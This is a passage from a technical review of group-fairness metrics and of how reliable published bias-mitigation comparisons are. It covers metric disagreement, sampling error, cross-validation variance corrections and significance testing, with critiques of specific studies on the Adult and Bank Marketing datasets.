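Chen and colleagues suggest that the error rate difference behaves differently from the other metrics because it depends on false positives and false negatives, while the others depend on positive predictions. This explanation is not quite precise, since average odds also uses false positives.

Let $\Delta$ stand for the men's value minus the women's, and let a bar stand for the plain average of the two. With $b$ as the base rate, the gap in favourable predictions is

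$$\bar{b}\,\Delta TPR + (1-\bar{b})\,\Delta FPR + \Delta b\,(\overline{TPR} - \overline{FPR})$$

and the gap in error rates is

$$-\bar{b}\,\Delta TPR + (1-\bar{b})\,\Delta FPR + \Delta b\,(1 - \overline{TPR} - \overline{FPR})$$

The parity formula adds the gaps in true and false positive rates, so shrinking either gap usually improves parity. The error formula subtracts one gap from the other. If women receive more favourable predictions, the classifier misses fewer high-earning women but wrongly predicts high income for more low-earning women, so their error rate can rise or fall.

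The table applies the formulas to four invented classifiers, using Adult's base rates of 31% for men and 11% for women. All gaps are absolute values.

| | Original | Equal odds | Equal shares | Always no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's TPR, FPR | 0.60, 0.10 | 0.55, 0.07 | 0.48, 0.04 | 0, 0 |
| Women's TPR, FPR | 0.45, 0.03 | 0.55, 0.07 | 0.64, 0.12 | 0, 0 |
| Parity gap | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0 |
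| Average odds difference | 0.11 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0.15 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Error rate gap | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

All four metrics improve from the original classifier to the one with equal odds. Moving from equal odds to equal shares improves parity further but brings back the gaps in odds and opportunity, now in women's favour. Parity and average odds therefore agree until an intervention reaches equal odds and disagree if it goes further. Goethals and colleagues found that most interventions fail to satisfy the metric they are judged by, which may explain why Chen and colleagues found such high correlations between these metrics.

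Learned fair representations often produces models close to the always-no classifier, which explains much of the method's strange record. That classifier has a gap only in error rates, so the method would rank near the top on three metrics and near the bottom on the fourth. Equalised odds post-processing leaves a smaller error rate gap unless it refuses everyone or approves everyone. When the odds are equal, only the last term of the formula remains, and in all other cases this term is smaller than the difference in base rates, which is the always-no classifier's gap. In the table, the gap is 0.08 for equalised odds post-processing and 0.20 for the always-no classifier.

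The error rate gap can shrink because the classifier makes more errors on the unprivileged group. In the table, equal shares cut the gap to 0.04 mainly by raising the error rate for women from about 9% to 15%, while the rate for men stayed near 19%.

When base rates differ between groups, only an uninformative classifier can satisfy both statistical parity and equalised odds. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, therefore recommend checking for unequal base rates before relying on statistical parity. Many legal and professional frameworks use statistical parity because it needs no true labels.

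### Friedler and colleagues' two groups of measures

Friedler and colleagues found two main sets of measures. The first contains the disparate impact ratio and the parity difference, and the second contains the true positive rate, true negative rate, accuracy and balanced accuracy, each calculated by demographic group. Measures in the second set also moved with overall accuracy, so Friedler and colleagues suggest that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy mainly concerns the first set.

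Friedler and colleagues' results only partly match those of Chen and colleagues. Both studies separate parity from measures based on overall accuracy. Friedler and colleagues also separate parity from the true positive rate, but Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between parity and equal opportunity.

One likely reason is that the studies correlate different things. Friedler and colleagues compared the values of the measures for one algorithm on one dataset, across splits and parameter settings. Chen and colleagues compared changes across many interventions, most of which move favourable predictions from the privileged group to the unprivileged group. In the 256 combinations of intervention and task that Chen, Li and colleagues examined, larger improvements in parity, average odds and equal opportunity all went with larger falls in the privileged group's selection, true positive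 and false positive rates, and with larger rises in the unprivileged group's. Because this shift affects all three metrics, they move together across interventions, even if they vary separately from one split to another.

The other possible reason is that some of Friedler and colleagues' measures may not be gaps between groups. They allow a group-based measure to be the mean of the groups' values, as well as a ratio or a difference. In the table of invented classifiers, the mean true positive rate is 0.525 for the original and 0.55 with equal odds, a small change even though a gap of 0.15 has closed. A mean like this describes performance, so it should follow accuracy.

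A third study supports Chen and colleagues on this point. In *Fair Enough*, Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) calculated 26 metrics for logistic regressions on seven datasets, including Adult and Bank Marketing. They tested the models with no intervention, with reweighing and with a method applied during training. They then grouped the metrics by correlation, which gave seven clusters. The parity gap, the true positive rate gap and the disparate impact ratio are in one cluster, and the error rate difference is in another.

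The clusters are fairly loose, since two groups of metrics needed an average correlation of only 0.43 to be joined, and strong negative correlations counted as similarity. The signed average odds difference was in the same cluster as parity, but the absolute version was not. The sign alone could explain this, because the absolute version does not reflect a change in the gap's direction.

Majumder and colleagues also counted how many of the 26 metrics moved towards their ideal value after reweighing. On Adult, 13 did and 13 moved away. On Bank Marketing, 16 moved towards the ideal, six moved away and four did not change. These counts are poor evidence for or against reweighing because many of the metrics are nearly identical. They do show how easily the choice of metrics could make reweighing appear to help or harm fairness.

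Improving one metric can make another worse. *Finding Representative Group Fairness Metrics Using Correlation Estimations* (2021) reports that, on COMPAS, training a model to satisfy one metric also improved the metrics that correlated highly with it and worsened those with a strong negative correlation.

The two findings at the start of this section are therefore largely compatible. Metrics that compare favourable predictions between groups tend to agree across interventions, but the error rate difference does not agree with them. Friedler and colleagues proposed using several metrics, at minimum the error rates for each class plus either the impact ratio or the parity difference. This set would make a nearly collapsed model easy to recognise, because its true positive rate would be close to zero.

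### Differences and ratios

The parity difference and the disparate impact ratio both compare the share of each group that receives a favourable prediction, and Chen and colleagues followed earlier studies in reporting only the difference. The two metrics can still rank methods differently when favourable predictions are rare, as in Bank Marketing. The table shows this with invented numbers. Its ratio is the smaller share divided by the larger, as in *Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms*, so 1 is the best value whichever group is ahead.

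| | Predicted to subscribe, under 25 | Predicted to subscribe, 25 and over | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 6% | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Method X | 8% | 4% | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Method Y | 3% | 1% | 0.02 | 0.33 |

Method Y is the fairest and the original classifier the least fair by the difference in selection rates between young and older clients. By the ratio of those rates, method X is the fairest and method Y is less fair than the original. Method Y has a small difference because it predicts few subscribers of any age, but it is still three times as likely to select a young client as an older one.

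Fairea's random replacement has a similar effect, because multiplying both shares by the same factor shrinks the difference but leaves the ratio unchanged. Optimising the difference in the hope of improving the ratio, a common practice according to *Metrics and methods*, could therefore produce a model like method Y.

Unlike the difference, the ratio also depends on which label one counts, and this changes the ranking here. For "no" predictions, the ratio is 0.98 under method Y and 0.96 under method X, so method Y is again the fairest.

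Under the usual cut-offs, the difference and the ratio can also disagree on whether a classifier is fair. According to Majumder and colleagues, AIF360 counts a difference between −0.1 and 0.1 as fair, and a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. When the unprivileged group has the smaller share, the two lower limits coincide only if the privileged group's share is 50%. Below 50%, the ratio is the stricter test. If neither group's share exceeds 10%, the difference always counts as fair, however unequal the shares are.

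On a dataset of student grades, Majumder and colleagues calculated six quantities both as a difference and as a ratio. For four of them, including the share of favourable predictions, the difference counted as fair and the ratio as unfair. The same cut-offs give the opposite result on German Credit, where the original model approved about 95% of applicants. The median difference of −0.164 fails there, while the median ratio of 0.836 passes.

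On Adult, the learned fair representations model that Goethals and colleagues tested predicted a high income for just 0.5% of people, and the gap between men's and women's rates was only 0.005. Because the data has about twice as many men as women, these figures imply that the lower rate was less than half the higher one, whichever sex had the higher rate. The model is therefore close to perfect when measured by the difference in rates, but falls far short of the four-fifths rule, which requires a ratio of at least 0.8.

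## How far results vary across folds, splits and seeds

A method's result changes with each split of the data. If reweighing leaves a gap of 0.06 and disparate impact removal leaves 0.08, the difference may come from the methods or from the people who happened to be in the test set. Results also depend on who is in the training set, random choices during training, and how researchers prepare the data. Repeating an experiment averages out only the factors that vary between repetitions.

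### Who is in the test set

The first of these effects can be calculated. If $n$ people in a group have the favourable label and the classifier finds a share $p$ of them, the standard error of the group's true positive rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This is largest at $p = 0.5$ and only a fifth smaller at 0.2 or 0.8. Even in a large dataset, $n$ can be small, because it includes only people with the favourable label.

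In the version of Bank Marketing that Franks and Miroshnikov used, 2,261 clients are younger than 25 or older than 59, so each of ten folds contains about 226 of them. This group subscribes more often than the overall rate of 11.3%. With an almost identical cut at 25 to 60, 33.9% of the smaller group subscribed, which suggests about 70 subscribers per fold. A true positive rate near 0.5 would then have a standard error of 0.06.

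The table gives approximate figures for a true positive rate of 0.5. The Adult rows use the full dataset, and the last row uses only the Bank Marketing records with no missing values.

| Group | Favourable labels, one fold of ten | Standard error | Favourable labels, 30% test set | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, men | 1,010 | 0.016 | 3,040 | 0.009 |
| Adult, women | 180 | 0.037 | 530 | 0.022 |
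| Bank Marketing, under 25 or over 59 | 70 | 0.060 | 210 | 0.035 |
| Bank Marketing, under 25 | 20 | 0.112 | 60 | 0.065 |

The standard error of a gap between two groups is the square root of the sum of the groups' squared standard errors. It is 0.04 for men and women in one fold of Adult, and about 0.07 for clients under 25 and older clients in a 30% test set, with nearly all of the latter coming from the younger group. A classifier with no true gap between these age groups would still show a gap of more than 0.13 in about one test set in 20.

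The parity difference is more precise than the equal opportunity difference because it uses everyone in each group. For a classifier that selects 10% of women and 25% of men, the parity difference has a standard error of about 0.011 in one fold of Adult, roughly a quarter of that for the equal opportunity difference.

Averaging absolute gaps adds a further problem, because sampling noise makes the average positive even when the true gap is zero. In that case, the average is about 0.8 standard errors. Chen and colleagues report absolute values averaged over 50 runs. If they took the absolute value in each run, a classifier with equal true positive rates would have an average equal opportunity difference of about 0.05 on Bank Marketing and 0.02 on Adult with sex as the protected attribute. A collapsed classifier would still average zero, because its true positive rate is exactly zero in every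 test set. Averaging absolute gaps therefore makes collapsed models look slightly fairer, even compared with a useful model that treats the groups equally.

### Training data and seeds

Some studies repeat the training with new seeds but keep the same split. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) shows that this averages out the effects of random choices in training, but leaves the error that comes from which people are in the test set. If the algorithm makes no random choices, repeated runs are identical and add no information.

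McConvey and colleagues reran one of their methods, which trains a logistic regression, with 20 seeds. Every metric for gender and for domestic or international status stayed the same. Only the false positive rate for the 778 students of unknown age changed, varying within a range of 0.005. The seed therefore hardly matters for this method, but the reruns don't show how much the metrics would change with other students.

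Results vary more between seeds for complicated models. Parikh and colleagues report that the equalised odds gaps of their ordinary and invariant models on Adult have standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.03 between seeds. At the tuned threshold, the two models' gaps differed by 0.12, which is several times larger, although the standard deviations are rough estimates because they come from only three seeds.

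*FairDiffuseVQVAE* (2026) tests a method that generates synthetic data, using Adult, Bank Marketing and COMPAS, and reports much larger variation. The method's two fairness ratios had standard deviations between seeds of 0.11 to 0.24, compared with about 0.005 to 0.07 for published methods. The paper averages results over three seeds, but if the standard deviation is 0.2, the average still has a standard error of about 0.12.

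Of the four methods compared here, reweighing and disparate impact removal are deterministic, so any effect of the seed comes from the base model. Learned fair representations depends on its starting point, and equalised odds post-processing changes some predictions at random.

### Random splits of Adult

A new random split changes both the training set and the test set. Friedler and colleagues used ten such splits to measure stability on Adult. They used only the dataset's training file and dropped 2,399 incomplete rows, which left 30,162 people, about 10,000 of them in each test set.

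They plotted the standard deviation of each algorithm's accuracy and disparate impact ratio, but did not give the values in the text. They described the variation within single algorithms as "tremendous". One method that constrains the classifier during training seemed to offer the best balance of accuracy and fairness between men and women, but its disparate impact ratio varied so much that they thought it might be a less desirable choice. This method's results varied much more when they defined groups by race and sex together than when they used either attribute alone.

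Sampling error in test sets of this size cannot explain very large variation in the ratio. For a classifier that selects 8% of women and 26% of men, the ratio is 0.31, with a standard error of about 0.02 from the test set. Variation well above that must come from training, so the algorithm learns noticeably different rules from overlapping samples of the same people. The study includes only one of the four methods, disparate impact removal, so it does not show which of the four is the most stable.

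### Why folds are not independent

Researchers often divide the standard deviation across folds by the square root of the number of folds and call the result a standard error. This assumes that the fold results are independent, but in ten-fold cross-validation any two models share eight of their nine training folds. Each record is also used to test one model and train the other nine, so one unusual record can affect all ten results.

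Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, prove that no formula can correct for this in every case. With $n$ records in folds of size $m$, the variance of the cross-validated error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sigma^2 + \frac{m-1}{n}\omega + \frac{n-m}{n}\gamma$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the error on one record. The covariance between two errors is $\omega$ if they are in the same fold, and so come from the same model, and $\gamma$ if they are in different folds.

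The proof depends on the sum of the three coefficients. An estimate of the variance would combine squares and products of the observed errors, but each of these also contains the square of the average error. That term cancels only if the coefficients add up to 0, and they add up to 1. Repeating the cross-validation with new folds doesn't help, because it uses the same records.

How much the dependence between folds matters varies with the data and the algorithm. Bengio and Grandvalet simulated a regression with 30 features and ten folds. On well-behaved data, the dependence mattered in small samples but faded in large ones because the models trained on different folds were nearly the same. When 5% of the records were outliers, the covariance between errors in different folds ($\gamma$) contributed about as much to the variance of the cross-validation estimate as the variance of individual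 errors ($\sigma^2$) did, even with 20 records for each parameter. Logistic regression on Adult is probably closer to the well-behaved case. Learned fair representations may be closer to the case with outliers, since the method can collapse on one training set and succeed on another.

### A corrected standard error

Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, studied repeated random splits instead of folds and proposed an approximate correction. Suppose that the result of a single split has variance $v$, and that the results of any two splits have correlation $\rho$. The average of $k$ results then has variance

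$$v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

The variance observed between splits, $s^2$, is on average only $v(1-\rho)$, because it misses whatever the splits have in common. As Eve and colleagues explain, the correction assumes that $\rho$ is roughly the share of the data used for testing. Substituting this share gives

$$\text{variance of the average} \approx \left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{n_{test}}{n_{train}}\right)s^2$$

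The uncorrected formula has only the $1/k$. The table shows how much the correction increases the standard error for several designs.

| Design | Results averaged | Test size / training size | Standard error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 10 | 1/9 | 1.45 |
| Biswas and Rajan | 10 | 3/7 | 2.3 |
| Friedler and colleagues | 10 | 1/2 | 2.4 |
| Chen, Li and colleagues | 20 | 3/7 | 3.1 |
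| Chen and colleagues | 50 | 3/7 | 4.7 |

A large multiplier means that the uncorrected formula greatly underestimates the standard error, because it treats each new split as new data. It does not mean that 50 splits are less precise than ten. With 70/30 splits, the corrected standard error stays above about 0.65 times the standard deviation between splits, however many splits one adds.

The correction is approximate, and rougher for cross-validation, where the test sets do not overlap. It is still common enough that the machine learning toolkit Weka includes a corrected t-test, *PairedCorrectedTTester*, which cites Nadeau and Bengio.

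The correction may be too pessimistic for some algorithms. With 20% of the data used for testing, it implies that 20 splits are as precise as one split with a test set 4.2 times as large. Eve and colleagues measured gains of 4.1 and 4.3 for two stable algorithms on simulated data, close to the predicted 4.2, but gains of up to about 11 on real data. Their measure covers only the noise from testing, not real differences in quality between the trained models, and they did not apply it to fairness metrics.

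They also found that the algorithm that wins on most single splits can have the lower average score. On a dataset of Yelp reviews, the language model XLM-RoBERTa beat BERT in roughly 70% to 85% of single-split runs, but BERT had a slightly higher average because XLM-RoBERTa sometimes failed badly. The learned fair representations method could produce the same pattern if it fails badly on a few splits.

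### Comparing two methods on the same splits

A difficult test set tends to be difficult for every method. When two methods use the same splits, researchers can subtract one result from the other within each split, which removes much of the variation the methods share. The table shows invented equal opportunity gaps from five 70/30 splits.

| Split | Method A | Method B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
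| 1 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Standard deviation | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.007 |

Method B has a significantly smaller gap when the methods are compared split by split. The paired differences have a corrected standard error of $0.0071 \times \sqrt{1/5 + 3/7}$, or 0.0056, and the difference of 0.02 is 3.6 times as large. With five splits, a t-test at the 5% level requires a ratio of 2.8. If one ignores the pairing and treats the splits as independent, the standard error rises to 0.02, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

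If a paper reports only each method's average and standard deviation, readers cannot calculate how much the paired differences between methods vary. Overlapping error bars do not show that two methods perform equally well, because one may still consistently outperform the other when both are compared on the same splits.

### Chen and colleagues' significance tests

Chen and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the 50 values from each of two methods together, without pairing them, and checks whether one method's values tend to be higher. The factor of 4.7 applies to the standard error of an average, so it cannot correct these p-values.

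The 50 random splits are independent draws from all possible splits of Adult's 45,222 rows, so the test is valid for checking whether two methods would still differ on new splits of those rows. It cannot show whether they would differ on a new sample of people, because every split reuses the same rows.

In a similar t-test with 50 independent results per method, a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations is significant. Applying the correction to each average, and treating the methods' results as unrelated, raises that threshold to about 1.9 standard deviations. The true threshold is probably lower because both methods are tested on the same people, but the published averages are not enough to work out by how much.

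Chen and colleagues also report Cohen's d, which divides a difference by the standard deviation, and call 0.8 or more a large effect. A difference that is large by this measure can be tiny in practice. In a 30% test set from Adult, the accuracy of a typical classifier has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so a difference of a quarter of a point could count as large. For the true positive rate of Bank Marketing clients under 25, the difference would have to be about five points.

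Running more tests also makes a false positive more likely. Comparing four methods in pairs takes six tests. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 26%. With four fairness metrics, the number of tests rises to 24 and the chance to 71%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.2% for 24 tests. It is strict, especially when the metrics are closely related.

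Chen and colleagues tested 938 combinations of intervention, task and base model on each metric, and their description of the statistics doesn't mention a correction for multiple comparisons. If no intervention had any effect, about 23 of the 938 would appear to improve fairness significantly by chance. They found significant improvements in the error rate difference for 24% of combinations, or about 225, so chance could account for up to about a tenth of them. Chance cannot explain the overall pattern, but any single significant result is less certain than its p-value suggests.

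### Averaging over many models

In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) argue that much of the unfairness reported on standard datasets comes from judging single models. They split each dataset ten times. For each split, they trained 101 models, each on a new training set made by drawing records at random from the original one, with repeats allowed. This method, called bootstrapping, imitates collecting the training data again.

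They then measured how often the models agree about each person in the test set. If $B_1$ of the $B$ models predict yes and $B_0$ predict no, the person's self-consistency is

$$1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

A person's consistency score is 1 when all the models agree on their prediction and about 0.5 when the models divide evenly, in which case the prediction depends on which model is used. With random forests on COMPAS, nearly a quarter of people scored close to 0.5. On Adult, most people scored above 0.9, but predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

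Cooper and colleagues also combined the 101 models into one classifier that predicts only when self-consistency is at least 0.75, which means at least 87 models make the same prediction. Otherwise it abstains and leaves the decision to another process. A second version abstains less often because it first averages groups of models.

Almost all of Cooper and colleagues' tasks were close to fair before any fairness intervention. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the average gap in false positive rates between white and non-white people was 2.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.8 across splits. Cooper and colleagues conclude that fairness interventions are often unnecessary on these datasets, and that researchers should revisit earlier experiments that relied on a few models.

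Adult is one of two exceptions. With random forests, the average gap in false negative rates between men and women was 6.3 points, and it fell to 4.1 with the first version of the combined classifier and to 5.8 with the second. The study also covers German Credit, a Taiwanese credit dataset, three of the tasks built to replace Adult, and mortgage applications from New York and Texas. It does not include Bank Marketing, so it provides no evidence that the age gap there would disappear.

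Cooper and colleagues report false negative rates on Adult of 11.6% for men and 5.3% for women, but these figures make more sense as shares of all men and all women. Otherwise, the forests would have found about nine in ten high earners, whereas classifiers on Adult usually miss a third or more, and the forests were wrong about 17% of people overall. If the figures are shares of everyone in each group, the forests missed about 37% of high-earning men and 48% of high-earning women, a gap of about 11 points in the opposite direction. The small standard deviation for women, 0.3 points, also fits this reading better. If the other datasets have the same problem, their small gaps are not the usual differences in error rates, and the claim that they are close to fair is weaker.

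A separate objection concerns the people on whom the classifier abstains. The published gap leaves them out, although someone still has to decide about them. If that decision is biased, the whole process can be unfair even when the classifier's own error rates match. On Adult, the first version was wrong about only 8% of the people it made predictions for, but it abstained especially often on men. Cooper and colleagues reply that the individual models were wrong about nearly 40% of the people on whom it abstained, so a prediction would often have been a mistake. They also rarely found such uneven abstention on other datasets.

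Averaging can widen the gap between groups. On the New York mortgage data, the difference in false negative rates between Hispanic and other applicants rose from 0.7 percentage points to 1.1 with the first version and 2.2 with the second, although both groups had fewer errors than before.

Few organisations also use an average over many models. If a bank trains one model, its clients are subject to that model's gap, even if averaging over another thousand models would cancel it out. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no single model that matches the average, which is one reason they recommend combining models. Averaging should not be expected to remove a parity gap on Adult, because the models learn from labels whose base rates differ by 20 points between groups. Cooper and colleagues also kept the hyperparameters fixed and limited other random choices, so their results show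 only the effect of changing the training data.

### Choices that splits do not average out

Variation between splits does not show the effect of data preparation, which stays the same in every split. Friedler and colleagues tested one preparation choice by running disparate impact removal on two versions of each dataset, one with all the racial categories and one with them merged into two groups. Accuracy was about the same in both versions for most base models, but support vector machines were consistently more accurate with two groups. The choice affected fairness less than accuracy.

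They suggest that the repair preserves more information when each group has more people to rank. Support vector machines may also suffer from the extra columns that the separate categories create. They recommend reporting results for several random splits and for more than one reasonable way of preparing the data.

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) later covered many more choices in *One Model Many Scores*. They propose a "multiverse analysis", a technique from psychology in which researchers list every reasonable decision, run all the combinations and report the whole range of results. In a case study on predicting public health insurance coverage, they found that decisions about the evaluation alone could give the same model vastly different fairness scores.

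A small multiverse analysis of Bank Marketing would try both full files and three age cutoffs, with and without rows that have unknown values, and with and without the length of the call. These choices combine into 24 versions of the dataset, or 96 results per intervention with four fairness metrics. Most papers report one version, and their error bars describe only the variation within it.

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern warn that someone could try many evaluations and publish only the one that makes a discriminatory model look fair. More random splits would not expose this, because they would only measure the result of the chosen evaluation more precisely. Readers could detect it if researchers published the other evaluations too, or fixed their choices before seeing the results.

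## Which published comparisons are reliable

Every number in a results table can be correct and the table can still fail to show which method is better. The problems described so far suggest eight checks:

- All methods use the same training and test records.
- The paper repeats the experiment on at least ten splits, or uses a very large test set, and states how much the results vary.
- It gives the size of the smaller group in each test set, and how many of its members have the favourable label.
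- All methods start from the same base model.
- Each method gets a similar search for its best settings, on records outside the test set.
- There is more than one fairness metric, with at least one for parity and one for error rates.
- The accuracy measure exposes a classifier that always predicts the commoner label, as balanced accuracy does.
- The paper counts the runs that failed or predicted one label for everyone.

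*Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey of 341 publications, found that 82% of methods had been compared with the untreated model, but the average publication used only 2.7 of the 81 datasets the survey found.

Sharing splits helps only if the analysis uses the pairing, and the common combination of the Mann-Whitney test and Cliff's delta does not. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) follows earlier software engineering studies in using it. Cliff's delta compares every run of one method with every run of the other, then subtracts the share of comparisons that one method wins from the share that the other wins. In the earlier example with five splits, method B had the smaller gap in every split, yet its Cliff's delta is only 0.28 out of a possible 1.

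Hyperparameter tuning can also change which intervention ranks best. An earlier benchmark tested seven interventions at a single hyperparameter setting and ranked HSIC best. *Different Horses for Different Courses* reran the seven on Adult with other batch sizes, learning rates and network designs, and two others matched or beat HSIC at some settings. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the methods that had done well elsewhere failed to converge, while two otherwise unremarkable ones gave good fairness scores. All seven work during training, but the same risk applies to learned fair representations, which has three weights to tune, and to disparate impact removal, which has a repair strength to tune.

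### The main studies

The group sizes in the table are estimates from the sizes of the datasets.

| | Friedler and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Cruz and Hardt | Simson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same splits | yes | not stated | yes | yes |
| Number of splits | 10 | 50 | 1 | 5 |
| Spread | standard deviations | significance and effect sizes | bootstrap intervals | spread of ranks |
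| Test group sizes | Adult: 370 high-earning women | Adult: 500 high-earning women; Bank Marketing: 60 young subscribers | 10,000 to 460,000 people in total | vary; smallest dataset has 118 rows |
| Same base model | for some methods | except methods that work during training | yes, by unprocessing | except methods that work during training |
| Tuned strength | yes | one setting | 50 random settings | one setting |
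| Fairness metrics | several | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Accuracy measure | includes balanced accuracy | includes balanced accuracy | accuracy | balanced accuracy, F1 |
| Failed runs | not reported | not reported | fitting times reported | charted |

Friedler and colleagues' claim that results vary widely between splits is reliable because they show the variation directly. Their suggestion that one method best balances accuracy and fairness on Adult is less reliable, since ten splits are too few to distinguish methods with such similar results.

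The broad contrasts in Chen and colleagues' study are reliable. Learned fair representations reduced accuracy far more than reweighing did across 56 combinations of task and base model, and the difference is too large to plausibly be noise. Their counts of how often each method ranks first on a single task are much less reliable, especially on Bank Marketing, because the method with the best average wins however narrow its lead, and no test checks whether the lead exceeds chance. The study also provides limited support for claims about datasets in general because, as Narla points out, its five datasets are the ones that come with AIF360.

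Cruz and Hardt's main claim is that group-specific thresholds match or beat the other methods they tested. This claim is reliable only for gaps in error rates on large census datasets, where using a single data split does little harm because the test sets have hundreds of thousands of people.

Simson and colleagues' conclusion that no intervention performs best in every scenario is also reliable, because it draws on 136 scenarios. Each scenario has only five splits, which is too few to rank the interventions reliably within it.

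Biswas and Rajan found that reweighing reduced bias in every Adult and Bank Marketing model. This finding is reliable because chance is unlikely to explain it, but their ranking of methods is not, because it ignores accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues' finding that results are unstable is also reliable, because it is based on 100 splits per dataset.

### The AIF360 experiment

Bellamy and colleagues tested nine interventions on Adult, German Credit and COMPAS. They plot four fairness metrics against balanced accuracy, averaged over 25 random splits, with error bars of one standard deviation. Their toolkit, AIF360, could already load Bank Marketing, but they left it out of the experiment.

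They concluded that reweighing and optimised pre-processing, which edits both features and labels, made the classifiers fairer with little loss of accuracy. Reject option classification also improved fairness, but it lowered accuracy and was "brittle". Equalised odds post-processing and its calibrated variant did not significantly change fairness or accuracy.

With 30% of the records for testing and 50% for training, the corrected standard error is

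$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{25} + \frac{0.3}{0.5}} = 0.8$$

times the standard deviation, so each bar is only slightly longer than one standard error. If the results before and after an intervention were unrelated, a change would have to exceed about 2.3 standard deviations to stand out from noise. The true threshold is probably lower, because the same people appear in both sets of results, but the paper gives no paired differences. The finding that equalised odds post-processing did nothing is therefore weak, since a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed.

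The design passes most of the other checks. Its main faults are that the data was prepared differently for disparate impact removal and adversarial debiasing, and that German Credit is small, which leaves only 300 people in each test set. Bellamy and colleagues note that the fairness results are much less certain on German Credit.

### An impact ratio of 0.943 on Bank Marketing

Wardani, Sa'adah and Nurjanah (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Bank Customers Data*, compared six AIF360 interventions on 42,639 clients, with age as the protected attribute. They judged the best to be adversarial debiasing, which trains a classifier against a second model that predicts each person's group. The table shows some of their results. XGBoost and LightGBM are two kinds of boosted trees.

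| | Impact ratio | Parity difference | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, untreated | 1.010 | 0.001 | 0.653 |
| LightGBM, untreated | 1.027 | 0.002 | 0.709 |
| XGBoost, equalised odds | 1.034 | 0.004 | 0.610 |
| XGBoost, reweighing | 2.131 | 0.280 | 0.487 |
| Adversarial model, debiasing off | 2.969 | 0.094 | 0.631 |
| Adversarial model, debiasing on | 0.943 | −0.004 | 0.647 |

Adversarial debiasing made the largest improvement because its base model started with by far the largest gap. Even after debiasing, that model is further from parity on both metrics than untreated XGBoost or untreated LightGBM. The study therefore fails the check for equal base models.

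It also gives one figure per model, without the number of splits or the spread. The winning model's ratio and difference together imply that it selected about 7% of clients. If 30% of the clients were in the test set and the age groups were equal in size, the ratio would have a standard error of about 0.06, and 0.943 would be within one standard error of 1. If the smaller group made up only 5% of clients, the standard error would be about 0.14. The differences between 0.943, 1.010 and 1.034 are too small to support a ranking.

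The drop from 2.969 to 0.943 is too large to be sampling error in such a test set. But with only one training run, we can't tell whether another seed would give the same improvement.

The poor result for reweighing looks like a programming error. The figures imply that the reweighed XGBoost model predicted subscriptions for 53% of the unprivileged group and 25% of the privileged one, although only about 12% of clients in the full version of this file subscribed. Its AUROC was below 0.5, worse than guessing. Reweighing keeps the overall base rate and should bring the groups closer together, so the weights alone are unlikely to have caused these results.

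### Reweighing with five base models

Hastings Blow, Qian and colleagues (2023) tested only reweighing in *Comprehensive Validation on Reweighting Samples for Bias Mitigation via AIF360*. They trained five base models on Adult and COMPAS, with race and sex as protected attributes, and reported balanced accuracy and five fairness metrics. They gave each result as a single number, without a measure of spread or the number of splits.

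They concluded that reweighing works mainly for decision trees. Before reweighing, the tree's balanced accuracy was 0.74 on Adult and 0.66 on COMPAS. Afterwards it was exactly 1.0 on all four tasks. No known classifier predicts income on Adult without error, so the tree was probably tested on its training data or had access to the labels. Its remaining parity difference for sex on Adult, −0.191, is close to the gap in the labels, as expected if its predictions matched them exactly.

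Other figures also look wrong. For race on Adult, the nearest-neighbour and logistic regression models match to four decimal places on balanced accuracy and four fairness metrics, both before and after reweighing. On COMPAS, the nearest-neighbour model's parity gap for race widened from 0.214 to 0.343 after reweighing. Standard nearest-neighbour code ignores record weights, so something else probably changed between the two runs. If something other than reweighing can move the gap by 0.13, the smaller fall for naive Bayes on the same task, from 0.248 to 0.178, is not convincing evidence that reweighing works.

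The results for sex on Adult are more credible. Reweighing reduced the parity gap from 0.335 to 0.086 for naive Bayes, from 0.358 to 0.071 for logistic regression and from 0.378 to 0.139 for the random forest. Balanced accuracy fell by two to three points. With a 30% test set, the standard error of each gap would be about 0.01, so the reductions far exceed sampling noise. These results contradict the paper's conclusion, since reweighing worked for three models other than the tree.

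### FairPrep

*Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) introduced FairPrep, a benchmarking tool built on AIF360. FairPrep covers reweighing, disparate impact removal, learned fair representations and optimised pre-processing. Users can run these methods on five datasets, including Adult and Bank Marketing, with a single split such as 70% training, 15% validation and 15% testing.

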